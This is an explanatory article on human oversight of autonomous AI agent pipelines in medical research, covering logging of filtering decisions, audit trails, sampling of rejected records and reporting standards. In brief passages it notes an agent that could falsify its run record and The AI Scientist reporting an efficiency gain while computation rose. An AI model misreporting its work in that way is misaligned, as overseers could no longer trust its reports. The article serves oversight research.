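# Human oversight of autonomous multi-agent AI pipelines in medicine: records of what was kept and discarded, stored files, and review before clinical use

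## Agent pipelines in medicine: what they keep, discard and save

Human oversight of AI pipelines in medicine means checking the work of AI programs before it reaches a patient. These programs run on large language models and search, sort and summarise medical information in many steps. Research groups and hospitals now link several of them into chains, in which each program passes on only part of what it received. The final result leaves out most of the material, so anyone who wants to check it depends on what the chain saved along the way.

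### Agents, pipelines and autonomy

In the simplest use of a language model, a person asks one question and gets one answer. For example, a doctor can paste in a discharge note, ask for a list of the medicines, and compare the reply with the note.

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes how an agent works towards a goal in a loop. The model plans an action, observes the result and revises its plan, repeating these steps until it has an output. The model itself only writes text. To run a search or a calculation, it writes a structured request, and the surrounding software, which Ahn calls the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. The harness also determines which tools and data the model can reach, and it keeps the logs. Ardic (2026) treats oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability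 of the agent, so somebody has to build it in.

A pipeline is a chain of agents in which each agent's output is the next one's input. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, observe that evaluation may then involve a whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, rather than one model with one output as before. A reader can check a single answer against its question and source, but after a long run may have only the last of several thousand intermediate results. An early mistake also affects everything after it. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage pipeline for systematic reviews (structured surveys of all the studies on a question) and point out that a study wrongly excluded at screening is lost to every later analysis.

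A pipeline has high autonomy when it runs from input to final output without a human approving the steps between. Meta-pipe does not meet this standard because it stops for human decisions at five points. A system that looks for signs of cognitive decline in patient notes comes much closer. It needs no human intervention or prompting after deployment, according to Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*.

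Autonomy in this sense is separate from what a system is allowed to do to a patient. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) grades medical models by their permitted actions. At the lowest level, a model only informs. At the next it extracts and aggregates information, then at the third it makes recommendations, and at the top it drafts orders or messages for a clinician to sign. A pipeline that only summarizes evidence ranks low on that scale but can still make thousands of choices in the process that no person approved.

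### Where medicine uses them

The literature describes four recurring uses of agents in medicine. Guideline developers use them to screen abstracts from literature searches, because screening, synthesis and quality assessment by hand take thousands of person-hours per guideline, according to the scoping review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*. Hospital teams use agents to search free-text notes for patients with a particular problem, such as the skin reactions to immune-based treatment in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026). Panels of agents with specialist roles work on a diagnosis or treatment plan. For example, *CARE-AD* predicts Alzheimer's disease from years of clinical notes, and *TumorBoard* (2026) covers brain cancer. Agents also analyse biomedical data by inspecting datasets,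 writing and debugging code, and plotting and interpreting the results.

### An example with 10,000 abstracts

In a hypothetical pipeline for a clinical guideline, a literature search returns 10,000 abstracts, 60 of which describe studies that bear on the question. A screening agent reads all 10,000, keeps 300 and drops 9,700. Other agents read the full texts of the 300, extract the data and write the summary that the clinicians receive.

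*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents and human experts update clinical guidelines together. Across twelve test datasets, the system's search found 25,744 records. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 1,369, and reading the full texts reduced them to 135.

Suppose that 54 of the 60 relevant abstracts are among the 300 that the agent keeps. The rest of the counts follow:

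| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Irrelevant | 246 | 9,694 | 9,940 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of relevant abstracts that the filter keeps, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant abstracts that it drops, here 9,694 of 9,940, or about 97.5%. The 9,700 dropped abstracts form the rejected set. The false omission rate is the share of that set that the filter should have kept, here 6 of 9,700, or about 0.06%. All three figures require a count of the relevant abstracts that were dropped, which the clinicians cannot get from the summary.

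The figure of 60 is an assumption. In practice, someone has to judge which items are relevant, and the measures are only as good as that judgement. Lin and colleagues used the decisions behind existing guidelines from NICE, the British guideline body, as their standard.

### Kinds of filtering decision

A filtering decision is an agent's decision to keep, drop, rank or merge an item, so that later steps receive only part of the material. The screening agent in the example makes 10,000 decisions of the most familiar kind, exclusion, in which it judges each item separately. For screening, meta-pipe prompts the model to mark each study as included, excluded or uncertain, with a rationale of one or two sentences and a confidence rating.

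Pipelines often exclude patients in several steps. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, the researchers needed scans from patients without dementia or structural brain disease. They ran a one-question prompt on 210,761 clinical summaries, then ran a second prompt with three questions on the 17,932 summaries that the first had selected. They excluded the patients whom the second prompt identified. If the first prompt misses a diagnosis, the second is not run on that summary and the patient stays in the reference group.

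Ranking with a cut-off can remove far more material without a decision on any individual item. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, a system with a library of 627 guideline documents, several times more text than its model could take in at once. For each patient, an agent writes up to five search queries, which retrieval software matches against titles and abstracts. The best matches go to the model up to a fixed length limit, which fits about six documents on average. The other 620 or so rank too low to fit, and no agent reads them to judge whether they are relevant.

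Quality control also acts as a filter when a failed check removes an item or reverses a verdict. In the pipeline for skin reactions, one agent classifies each patient from retrieved passages and a critic agent then evaluates the classification. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026) describes a longer series of checks for physiological recordings, in which candidate rules go through a threshold audit, automated checks and review by a human curator. Such checks can discard good material. In the guideline example, a sound trial with a badly scanned results table might fail a consistency check and be dropped from the analysis.

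The meta-pipe pipeline removes duplicate records without a human decision. A single trial can produce several database records and, years later, a follow-up paper with a similar title. If the software treats the follow-up as a copy of the first report, it deletes the long-term results.

Summarising removes some of the information within an item. No item is marked "drop", so it is easy to forget that anything was selected. AMIE condenses a patient's symptoms, medicines and family history into a short summary that its agents carry from visit to visit. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of agents in cardiology, describes ClinNoteAgents, a system that shortens clinical notes by 60% to 90%.

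The last kind is overruling an agent that disagrees with the others, which happens only where several agents judge the same thing. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), several agents label each clinical trial "yes", "no" or "maybe" and give a brief reason. If they disagree, an inspector agent sends each of them follow-up questions and they label the trial again, up to a fixed number of rounds. A human reviews only the trials still in dispute at the end and those the agents agree to label "maybe". If four agents label a trial "no" and a fifth changes its "yes" to "no" in the second round, the decision becomes final without human review, and the fifth agent's original reason survives only if the system saved the first round. Similarly, AMIE merges four draft treatment plans into one, and an option that appears in only one draft may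 be missing from the final plan.

### Output, trace and audit trail

The output of a run is what the recipient gets, such as the clinicians' summary. The pipeline may also keep a trace, the raw record of messages between agents, tool calls and their results, and times. TumorBoard's trace of each run includes fingerprints of the model and the prompts, a snapshot of the retrieved material, the agents' messages and a safety component's decisions.

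An audit trail must meet a stricter standard than a trace, as a time-ordered, protected record of events and decisions from which someone can reconstruct the run. Under the auditability principle in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards. Even a very large trace can fall short if someone can edit it or if it covers only some of the agents. Ye and colleagues report that systems built from many tools and services often lack an unbroken record from the first step to the last, which makes failures hard to reconstruct.

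When a system logs each filtering decision, how much of that decision a later reader can recover depends on what the entry contains. GUIDE shows a rationale and a confidence level for every inclusion and exclusion, and meta-pipe writes its screening decisions to a file. Other entries may contain little more than the answer. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* presents a tool that checks journal articles for practices such as data sharing, and it restricts most of the model's answers to a single word or digit. The tool's developers tried asking for justifications but stopped, partly because the request altered the answers. Asking a model for its reasons may therefore change its decisions. The reasons it gives may also be wrong, and Ye and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can sound plausible without reflecting what drove its answer.

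The trace has no entry for other decisions, but a reader could infer them from it. If the trace lists the six guideline documents that AMIE retrieved, a reader could compare that list with the full library to find the ones it left out. This works only if the library still exists as it was when AMIE searched it, and it doesn't show why those documents were left out. A reader could identify the 9,700 dropped abstracts in the same way, by comparing the search results with the 300 that the agent kept.

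Some decisions leave no record. For example, an agent might condense a long patient history into a paragraph that omits an allergy, and the pipeline might store only that paragraph. A reader would have to check the original chart to learn that anything had been left out. Human review can leave a similar gap. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in clinical coordination, notes that when a clinician reviews a suggestion in the ordinary way, the record usually doesn't include the rationale.

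### The three tasks of oversight

Human oversight of a medical agent pipeline consists of recording its decisions, keeping its artefacts and choosing where people review its work. Singapore AISI's list of safeguards for agents includes similar measures, such as tamper-evident logs, structured capture of tool calls and outputs, and approval gates before high-stakes actions.

In the guideline example, recording the decisions means keeping an entry for each of the 10,000 abstracts, including the dropped ones. Each entry gives the verdict, the agent that gave it and the version of the instructions that agent followed. Later merges and exclusions need entries too.

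Artefacts are the files and objects that a run produces or uses, such as the abstracts as the search returned them, the 300 full texts, the table of extracted data, the scripts and the drafts of the summary. Without them, a reviewer can see that the agent excluded a study but cannot judge whether it should have. Artefacts also record the result's provenance, meaning the inputs, steps and actors that produced it. A figure in the clinicians' summary has good provenance if a reader can trace it through the extraction table to a page in a particular paper.

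A review point is a place where the pipeline stops, or holds an output, until a person has examined it. Its position limits what that person can catch. A clinician who reads only the finished summary can spot a clumsy recommendation but is unlikely to notice a missing trial. A librarian who sees a sample of the rejected records before the full-text stage might find one. GUIDE has several review points, at which experts verify the clinical question at the start, settle disagreements between agents over full texts and extracted data, and deliberate on the final recommendation.

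An auditor agent can do part of the checking. This is an AI agent that reads the record of another agent's work and looks for errors. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating review of research on human-AI collaboration, uses an auditor from a different model family. At each of three steps, the auditor draws a random sample of 30 papers and judges them independently. Like a human reviewer, an auditor agent needs the record, and it could sample the 9,700 dropped abstracts only if the pipeline had kept them.

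## Why discarded items cannot be checked from the final output

A clinician who doubts the summary in the guideline example could check all 300 abstracts that the screening agent kept. This would expose irrelevant studies among them, but it would reveal nothing about the 9,700 abstracts that the agent dropped. A more careful or skilled reader would face the same limit, because two different runs can leave identical files.

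### Identical files from different runs

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) argues that a reviewer who sees only the results of a computational study carried out by AI agents cannot always tell whether the study is acceptable. For example, a results folder may lack a file, such as a validation on patients from a second hospital. One approved plan may require that file to support the study's claim, while another makes it optional. The study is then unacceptable under the first plan and acceptable under the second, although the folder is the same. A reviewer who applies a fixed rule to the folder must return the same verdict in both cases, so any definite verdict is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because each verdict would still have the same probability in both cases. Since the folder doesn't show which plan was approved, the reviewer may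 do best to abstain.

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove a matching result for filters. Someone who judges only the kept items cannot put a useful upper limit on how many relevant items the filter missed. Suppose the clinician has judged all 300 kept abstracts correctly. Those judgements would be the same whether none of the 9,700 dropped abstracts is relevant or all of them are. Any method that relies on them therefore gives the same limit in both cases, and that limit must be 9,700 to be correct in the second.

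The proof covers methods that must work for any pattern of relevance, but reviewers often already know something about which studies are relevant. A cardiologist who remembers a large trial will notice that the summary doesn't mention it. But this knowledge comes from outside the output and covers only the studies the cardiologist remembers.

### The approved plan and the expected-run list

Waks and Glocker's remedy is to supply the outside knowledge before the run, in a "study contract" that a human approves. The contract fixes the question, the data, the groups to compare, the measures, the evidence each claim will need and the changes the agent may make on its own. The agent can propose a new version but cannot approve it. Software also computes a digest of the contract, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, so that unapproved edits can be detected. A reviewer can then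 compare the approved study with the one the agent ran.

The expected-run list is the part of the contract that covers missing items. In Waks and Glocker's example, the plan calls for 24 jobs and 20 succeed. The 20 results may look perfectly consistent, but if the four failures happened to be the runs in which the new method did worst, the average over the other 20 would make the method look better than it is. The list requires the record to account for all 24 jobs. A job that the agent retries counts as one job with several attempts, so retries cannot inflate the total. Rules fixed in advance determine how to treat the missing results, and averages need not always be divided by 24.

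For the guideline, the list would hold the identifiers of the 10,000 abstracts returned by the search. By the end of the run, each one needs a status, such as kept, dropped, merged as a duplicate or failed to load. If only 9,940 have a status, the pipeline lost 60 abstracts without a decision, perhaps because a batch timed out, and the summary would not show this.

The list does not reveal every error. An abstract that the agent wrongly dropped still has a status, so the count is correct despite the mistake. A study that the search never found is not on the list. Waks and Glocker also assume that the agent cannot rewrite the record of what ran. Without that protection, the agent could report 24 outcomes regardless of what had happened.

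Waks and Glocker argue that the contract can fix the rules for adapting without fixing every step the agent takes. They are answering the objection that a plan fixed in advance stifles research, since much of a research agent's value lies in changing course when early results are unexpected. The rules specify which decisions may depend on results, when the agent may stop, how the expected-run list may grow or shrink, and which departures need fresh approval. Anything beyond the rules becomes a formal amendment or an exploratory branch whose claims carry less weight. In the guideline example, the rules might let the agent add search terms and append the new abstracts to the list, but not loosen the inclusion criteria after seeing the trial results.

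The reply is sound in principle, but Waks and Glocker have built only a small part of it. Their software enforces the rules for admitting and retrying jobs, and they tested it in a single integration run. Early stopping and most other kinds of adaptation are specified but not built. Someone also has to anticipate which unexpected events are worth allowing for.

### A test with 18 AI judges

Waks and Glocker tried the argument on eight pairs of study packages they wrote themselves. Each pair consisted of a sound study and a copy with one planted fault. A conventional program compared every package with its approved plan, using a rule written for that pair's fault. It blocked all eight altered studies and none of the sound ones.

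Eighteen AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then judged the same 16 packages, one at a time. They did not see the approved plan or know that each package had a twin. Each model could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain. The number of judges that caught each fault varied enormously:

| Planted fault | Judges that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Approved and executed configurations have different digests | 18 |
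| Compared groups received unequal computing budgets | 17 |
| Claim of general validity rests on internal data only | 17 |
| List of files needed to reconstruct the study is incomplete | 17 |
| Executed workload differs from the approved one | 16 |
| A file does not match its recorded digest | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split or grouped | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

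In the first six rows, the package contained signs of the fault, usually two parts that were inconsistent with each other. In the last two rows, something was missing, and only the approved plan would have shown that it should have been included.

The judges never called an altered package clean. Of their 144 judgements on altered packages, 104 reported a defect, 32 were abstentions and 8 ended in technical failure. They reached a verdict less often on the sound packages, with 74 clean verdicts, one false alarm, 63 abstentions and 6 failures.

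The comparison between the program and the judges is weak evidence, as Waks and Glocker acknowledge. The program had the approved plan and the rule to apply, while the judges had neither and faced a much more open task. The program's perfect score could therefore be due to better information, an easier task or a better method of checking, and the design cannot separate these explanations. Waks and Glocker propose a comparison in which both sides get the same information but have not run it.

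The prompt listed a missing data split and a missing results file among the defects to look for, but it also told the judges to abstain if the package held too little information. A judge that abstained over the missing results file was therefore arguably following instructions. The 288 judgements are also repeated assessments of only eight pairs made for the test, so they give no error rate for real studies. The logical argument does not depend on the test, which illustrates the kinds of fault that a reader of the files might still catch.

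Lack of information is only part of the reason omissions are hard to detect, because AI judges often miss them even when they have the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges both a clinical note and the transcript of the consultation behind it. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the error added or altered something, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the version without the error in 79% to 94% of pairs. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suspect that an open-ended question about whether anything is missing gives the model no text to check.

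Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions. The eight basic designs ran without a reasoning budget, and models with one may do better. Outside medicine, *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports a similar weakness, which shrank when placeholders marked the gaps. A list of expected runs helps in the same way, because checking what happened to a specific run is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

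### Losses across several filters

A complete list would show that the pipeline handled every abstract, but not that it handled them well. Small error rates add up when several filters follow one another. Suppose that the guideline pipeline screens abstracts with a sensitivity of 0.95 (a little better than before), reads full texts with a sensitivity of 0.97 and runs a quality check with a sensitivity of 0.96. Of the 60 relevant papers, 57 survive the first filter, about 55 the second and about 53 the third:

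60 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 53

Each filter looks excellent on its own, but together they lose nearly 12% of the relevant evidence. Ten successive filters, each with a sensitivity of 0.95, would leave only 36 of the 60 relevant papers. Multiplying the sensitivities is valid if each one is measured on the relevant papers that reach that filter. A sensitivity measured on another collection may not apply, because the papers that survive the early filters may be easier or harder to judge than average.

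The pipeline dropped about four of the seven lost papers after the first filter, from among at most 300 full texts, and a person could reread every text it dropped at that stage. The rest are harder to recover because they are somewhere among 9,700 abstracts.

### Sampling the rejected set

The natural check is to draw a random sample of the rejected set and have a person read it. With 300 abstracts out of 9,700, each of the three missed papers has about a 3% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

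1 − (1 − 300/9,700)³ ≈ 9%

So about ten times out of eleven, the reader finds nothing wrong.

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a sample with no relevant items. If a share p of the rejected set is relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant items in a row is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, or roughly 3 divided by 300. Finding no relevant items in a sample of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the rejected set is relevant. Halving that limit requires reading about twice as many abstracts, 598 by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's calculation.

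If up to 1% of the 9,700 rejected papers could be relevant, the filter may have missed 97, which is more than all the relevant papers in the example. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress that a limit on the share of relevant papers in the rejected set is not a limit on sensitivity. The pipeline's first filter kept 57 relevant papers, so with 97 possibly missed, reviewers can conclude from the sample only that it caught at least 57 of 154, or 37%. Its true sensitivity is 95%, but reviewers could not establish that from the sample even if it contained no relevant papers.

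Published reviews have the same problem. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) checked a sample of 200 of its 980,323 discarded records and found none that were eligible. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is still about 14,700 missed papers, roughly as many as the study kept. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) found one miss in 207 sampled exclusions, which suggests about nine missed records in total, with an interval from roughly zero to 50.

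A tighter guarantee takes far more reading. Suppose the guideline group wants to rule out four or more missed papers with 95% confidence. If a reader examines a share f of the rejected set, the chance of overlooking all of four missed papers is about (1 − f)⁴. This falls to 5% when f is about 53%, which means reading some 5,100 abstracts. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the reader finds no missed papers. If three papers were actually missing, a sample of that size would include at least one of them 89% of the time. The group would then recover a paper but could no longer rule out four or more missed papers with 95% confidence.

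Smarter sampling can't bring the number down very far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for every valid audit, including one that picks each item in the light of the last or reads the whole kept set as well. When nothing is missing, the audit must on average read at least

(1 − β − δ) × N / m

rejected items. Here N is the size of the rejected set and m is the number of misses to rule out. The other two terms are error rates: δ is the chance of passing a filter that missed m items or more, and β is the chance of failing to clear one that missed none. With both at 5%, the guideline group has to read about 2,180 abstracts.

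Adjusting the filter after a bad sample and trying again until a sample comes up clean breaks the guarantee, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), which deals with large document searches and describes the practice as common. If a poor filter has a 5% chance of passing each time, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that sampled items used to improve a filter cannot then be used to certify it, so the new version needs a fresh sample.

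### Reading more of the borderline cases

A reviewer can do better than a plain random sample when the pipeline records the agent's confidence in each verdict. Suppose the screening agent marked 700 of its 9,700 rejections as low-confidence, and all three missed papers are among them. A sample of 300 drawn only from those 700 has an 81% chance of containing at least one, against 9% for a sample from the whole set. Reading all 700 would recover all three. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), the reviewers sampled a larger share of the rejected records where the model's confidence was lower.

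When a sample over-represents some groups, estimating the overall error rate requires weighting each group's result by the group's full size. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 excluded records, with small categories deliberately over-represented, and found seven that belonged in the review. The raw error rate is 5.7%, and the weighted estimate is 4.5%. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) cites earlier work in which a weighted estimate of this general type was more accurate than uniform sampling.

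The method fails when the agent is confidently wrong. For example, the three missed trials might use an outdated name for the disease that the agent doesn't recognise. They would then be among the 9,000 high-confidence rejections, and a reviewer who reads only borderline cases would never see them.

A reviewer can guard against this by also sampling the confident group, but the rule of three applies there too. A reviewer who reads all 700 borderline abstracts and 300 from the confident group without finding a miss still can't rule out about 90 misses. Sampling borderline cases more heavily makes errors much easier to find if the agent's confidence is a good guide, but hardly lowers the limit on how many could remain if it isn't.

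Rare errors are hard to study even in a sample that favours them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately to collect more true errors. It was still difficult to reach the target of 100, and the estimates of sensitivity remained imprecise.

### The cost of checking

At half a minute each, reading 5,100 abstracts takes about 43 hours, while a person could screen all 10,000 from scratch in about 83 hours. A guideline group that insisted on the tighter guarantee would therefore lose about half the time it saved by using an agent.

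Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, count a research agent as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewers may use the output, the cited sources and a provenance graph, which is a stored map linking each claim to the sources and reasoning steps behind it. An agent does not meet this standard if reviewers have to rerun its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

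Rasheed and colleagues' main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. It reported an improvement in training efficiency although computation had risen by 23%. Independent evaluators spent hours in the code and logs to work out what had happened, which Rasheed and colleagues compare to the effort of doing the research itself. To measure this burden, they suggest timing how many minutes an expert needs to verify each claim in a sample, or counting the steps and sources behind each claim.

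They do not specify how much less effort is enough, or whose effort checking should be compared with. An agent can write a report in minutes, and a person will seldom check it faster than that. It makes more sense to compare checking with the effort a person would need to do the same work by hand, as in the example of the abstracts.

Critics object that provenance graphs take a lot of resources to maintain and that constant checking slows the agent down. Rasheed and colleagues reply that software can check a graph in milliseconds per claim, and that a small delay matters little compared with the hours lost to a bad report. Their reply is convincing for claims that the report makes, but much less so for discarded items, because the graph is built from the sources that feed the answer. Every sentence of the guideline summary could trace back to a sound paper while three relevant trials were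 missing from the graph.

An auditor agent could reduce the reviewing work by reading all 9,700 abstracts, but it will make mistakes too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to allow for an imperfect reader of a random sample by dividing the limit by the reader's sensitivity. If the reader recognises at least 80% of relevant papers, the limit of 97 missed papers rises to about 121. The 80% must hold for every kind of paper, not just on average. An auditor agent that fails to recognise the same outdated disease name as the screening agent would read all three missing trials and still reject them.

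## How filtering decisions are recorded

When a check finds that an agent wrongly dropped an abstract, the reviewer has to find out why, because the same mistake may have removed others. Whether they can depends on what the pipeline recorded at the time. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with almost no record. For a review of AI in heart scans, an agent chose 135 of 1,415 titles. It saw only the first 118 characters of each title and no abstracts, and it gave no scores. The researchers did not keep the prompt.

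The researchers kept the list of titles, so a second agent could screen the 1,280 rejected records again. It read the full titles and abstracts and followed a written protocol with fixed codes for its reasons. It found 110 more eligible records, almost as many as the 121 the review had already included. The first agent may have missed these records because the titles were shortened or its instructions were too narrow. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since the researchers wanted a prioritised sample rather than every relevant study. Without the first agent's prompt or reasons, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

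### A record of one exclusion

Suppose the screening agent in the guideline example drops abstract 4,817, which describes a trial that enrolled some teenagers. A full record of the decision could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | Abstract 4,817 of 10,000, with its database number |
| Stage | Title and abstract screening |
| Agent and model version | Screening agent, run 12, with the exact model version and version 3 of the prompt |
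| Criterion applied | Criterion 2: participants are aged 18 or over |
| Evidence quoted | "patients aged 16 years and over" |
| Score and threshold | Probability of relevance 0.22; threshold for keeping 0.30 |
| Verdict | Exclude |
| Reason | The trial enrolled participants under 18 |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:42:07 UTC |
| Later reversal | A librarian reinstated the abstract on 16 October because it gives separate results for adults |

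The identifier lets software match the entry against the expected-run list. The criterion and the prompt version help a reviewer find similar mistakes. If the librarian concludes that the agent reads criterion 2 too strictly, a search for that criterion will find every other abstract the agent dropped under it. The score shows this was a fairly close decision. If the group later lowers the threshold to 0.20, it can recover the abstract without running the agent again.

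*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for screening studies that stores most of these fields in an ordinary spreadsheet. One sheet has a row for every decision, with the verdict, reason, time, stage, and identifiers for the record and reviewer. When the reviewer is a language model, the row also holds the probability of inclusion it assigned and the passages it cited. A second sheet has a row for every run of the model, with the model's name and settings, the prompt, a copy of the eligibility criteria and the threshold. Each AI decision includes the identifier of its run, so the tool stores the prompt once per run instead of repeating it for every decision.

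The extension also gives every reviewer a separate row. If two reviewers disagree about a full text, a third vote can decide without overwriting the first two. A pipeline in which several agents vote could likewise record each agent's vote in each round separately. The record would then keep an agent's original "yes" even if the agent later changed its vote to match the others.

At the full-text stage, reviewers choose the reason for exclusion from an ordered list, picking the highest one that applies. This makes reasons easy to count and compare, but a trial with the wrong population and the wrong outcomes is recorded only under population. A group that later widened its population criterion would have to check the trial's outcomes again.

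The quotation field works less well for exclusions based on missing information. If an agent drops a trial because the abstract doesn't say how many patients died, there is no sentence to quote. The agent can only name the outcome it looked for, and a person has to read the whole abstract to confirm that it isn't there.

Other kinds of filtering decision need slightly different fields. A ranking with a cut-off needs fields for each item's rank and the cut-off position. A merge needs fields for the identifier of the surviving record and the reason for treating the two records as the same. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for systematic reviews that logs a reason for each duplicate it removes. The system compares titles and authors, but never merges two records with different database identifiers. A long-term follow-up with its own identifier would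 therefore stay in, even if its title closely matched that of the original trial.

### Counting exclusions with PRISMA

Medicine already has a standard way to account for excluded studies. PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, includes a flow diagram that shows how many records entered and left each stage. The diagram counts the records identified, the duplicates and other records removed before screening, the records screened, the reports sought in full, the reports assessed and the studies included.

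The diagram covers software exclusions at two stages. Records that a tool removes before screening are counted on a separate line, "Records marked as ineligible by automation tools". At the screening stage, reviewers should give separate counts for records excluded by a tool and by a human. Under EQUATOR Network's *8. Selection Process*, which sets out the matching checklist item, authors should also report whether they excluded any records on a machine's assessment alone. For a classifier trained on the review's own records, they should report the version, the validation and any threshold for removal.

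Checking the totals in a flow diagram can show that records are missing. In one completed diagram, *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*, the search found 268 records and the reviewers removed 54 duplicates and nothing else. That leaves 214, but the next box lists only 209 as screened. A reader can't tell which five records are unaccounted for because the diagram contains only totals.

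The same diagram shows that PRISMA requires little explanation for early exclusions. The reviewers excluded 192 records at screening without giving reasons, and four reports at full text with a reason for each. This was a sensible compromise when people did the screening, because writing thousands of reasons by hand takes too long. An agent can write them all in little extra time, but the present format would still let the guideline group report its 9,700 rejected abstracts as a single number.

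After the last box of the flow diagram, researchers still choose which of the included studies to combine in each statistical analysis. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends that they report how they chose, because these choices often involve subjective judgement and can alter the result. Reviews often omit this information, according to the paper.

Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, propose an extension called PRISMA-trAIce. Researchers using it would report the full prompts, the model versions and settings, the share of AI outputs that people checked, and separate counts of AI and human exclusions at every stage that used AI. The group that oversees PRISMA does not endorse the extension. Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA-trAIce*, object that the extension's developers used the PRISMA name without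 following the group's consensus process. They agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools and say an official version is coming.

ReviewPilot goes further than these checklists by connecting the totals to individual records. Its diagram shows each record as a small square that keeps its position in every box it passes through, so a reader can follow one record to the point where it left. For each screened record, the agent writes a one-sentence reason that names the deciding rule and picks one of five levels from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The system drops only records at the two lowest levels. It keeps uncertain records and any record for which the model call failed.

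Software then checks whether the rule is on the approved list and whether the quoted words appear in the title or abstract. If either check fails, the system flags the exclusion for a human, but the record stays excluded unless someone acts. To reverse a decision, a researcher must select a rule and give a reason. The original decision stays in the history, and the system marks as out of date any later results that depended on it.

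Xue and colleagues ran the whole process on studies of language models in biomedicine. The search returned 3,000 records, of which screening kept 1,705. The system couldn't retrieve 336 of these and failed to extract data from seven more, which left 1,362 for full-text assessment. The agent excluded 21 and kept 1,341. The numbers add up here. Missing PDFs accounted for the loss of sixteen times as many papers as full-text assessment did, so they are the first place to check for lost evidence.

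The search took at most 1,000 results from each of three databases and reached that limit in all three. It very probably cut off other matching records before the first box of the diagram, so the diagram does not show them.

The researchers inspected 22 screening decisions in this review and reinstated four records, then inspected 22 in another and reinstated three. They had picked these decisions partly because the system had flagged them, so the figures are not error rates. They do show that people can use such a record to find and reverse a decision. Xue and colleagues leave it to later studies to measure whether the record saves reviewers time or improves their decisions. Most published designs also leave this unmeasured, so they are much stronger evidence that such a record can be built than that it works.

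### Tracing a claim back with LEDGER

A screening record shows what happened to one abstract, but a clinician may start with a sentence in the finished summary and ask what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that maps an agent's claims to the work behind them. The software runs alongside the agent and doesn't rely on the agent to report its own steps.

The prototype first captures the session from the coding agent Codex, which can trigger a small program whenever a session starts, the user sends a request, a tool runs or the agent stops. The prototype logs each of these events and, because the log can miss some, also copies the full transcript unchanged.

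Ordinary code then sorts the transcript into *trace records*, such as messages, tool calls, results and times. Each record links back to its place in the original. If the code doesn't recognise a line, it notes the gap.

A language model called the tracer agent builds the next two layers. It first groups trace records into *evidence nodes*. Each evidence node is either one unit of work, such as a command with its output, or one artefact, such as a table or plot. The agent then groups the evidence nodes into *workflow nodes*, which are phases of the task such as inspecting the data, running the analysis, validating it and stating a claim.

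Finally, the tracer agent adds six types of links. In the guideline example, an extraction script "uses" the full texts and "produces" a data table. The table is "checked_by" a later count of its rows and "supports" a sentence in the summary. The other two types are "frames", for a requirement that sets the context of a step, and "informs", for a result that shapes a later one. A reader can start at the sentence, follow the links to the table and the script, and open the original records.

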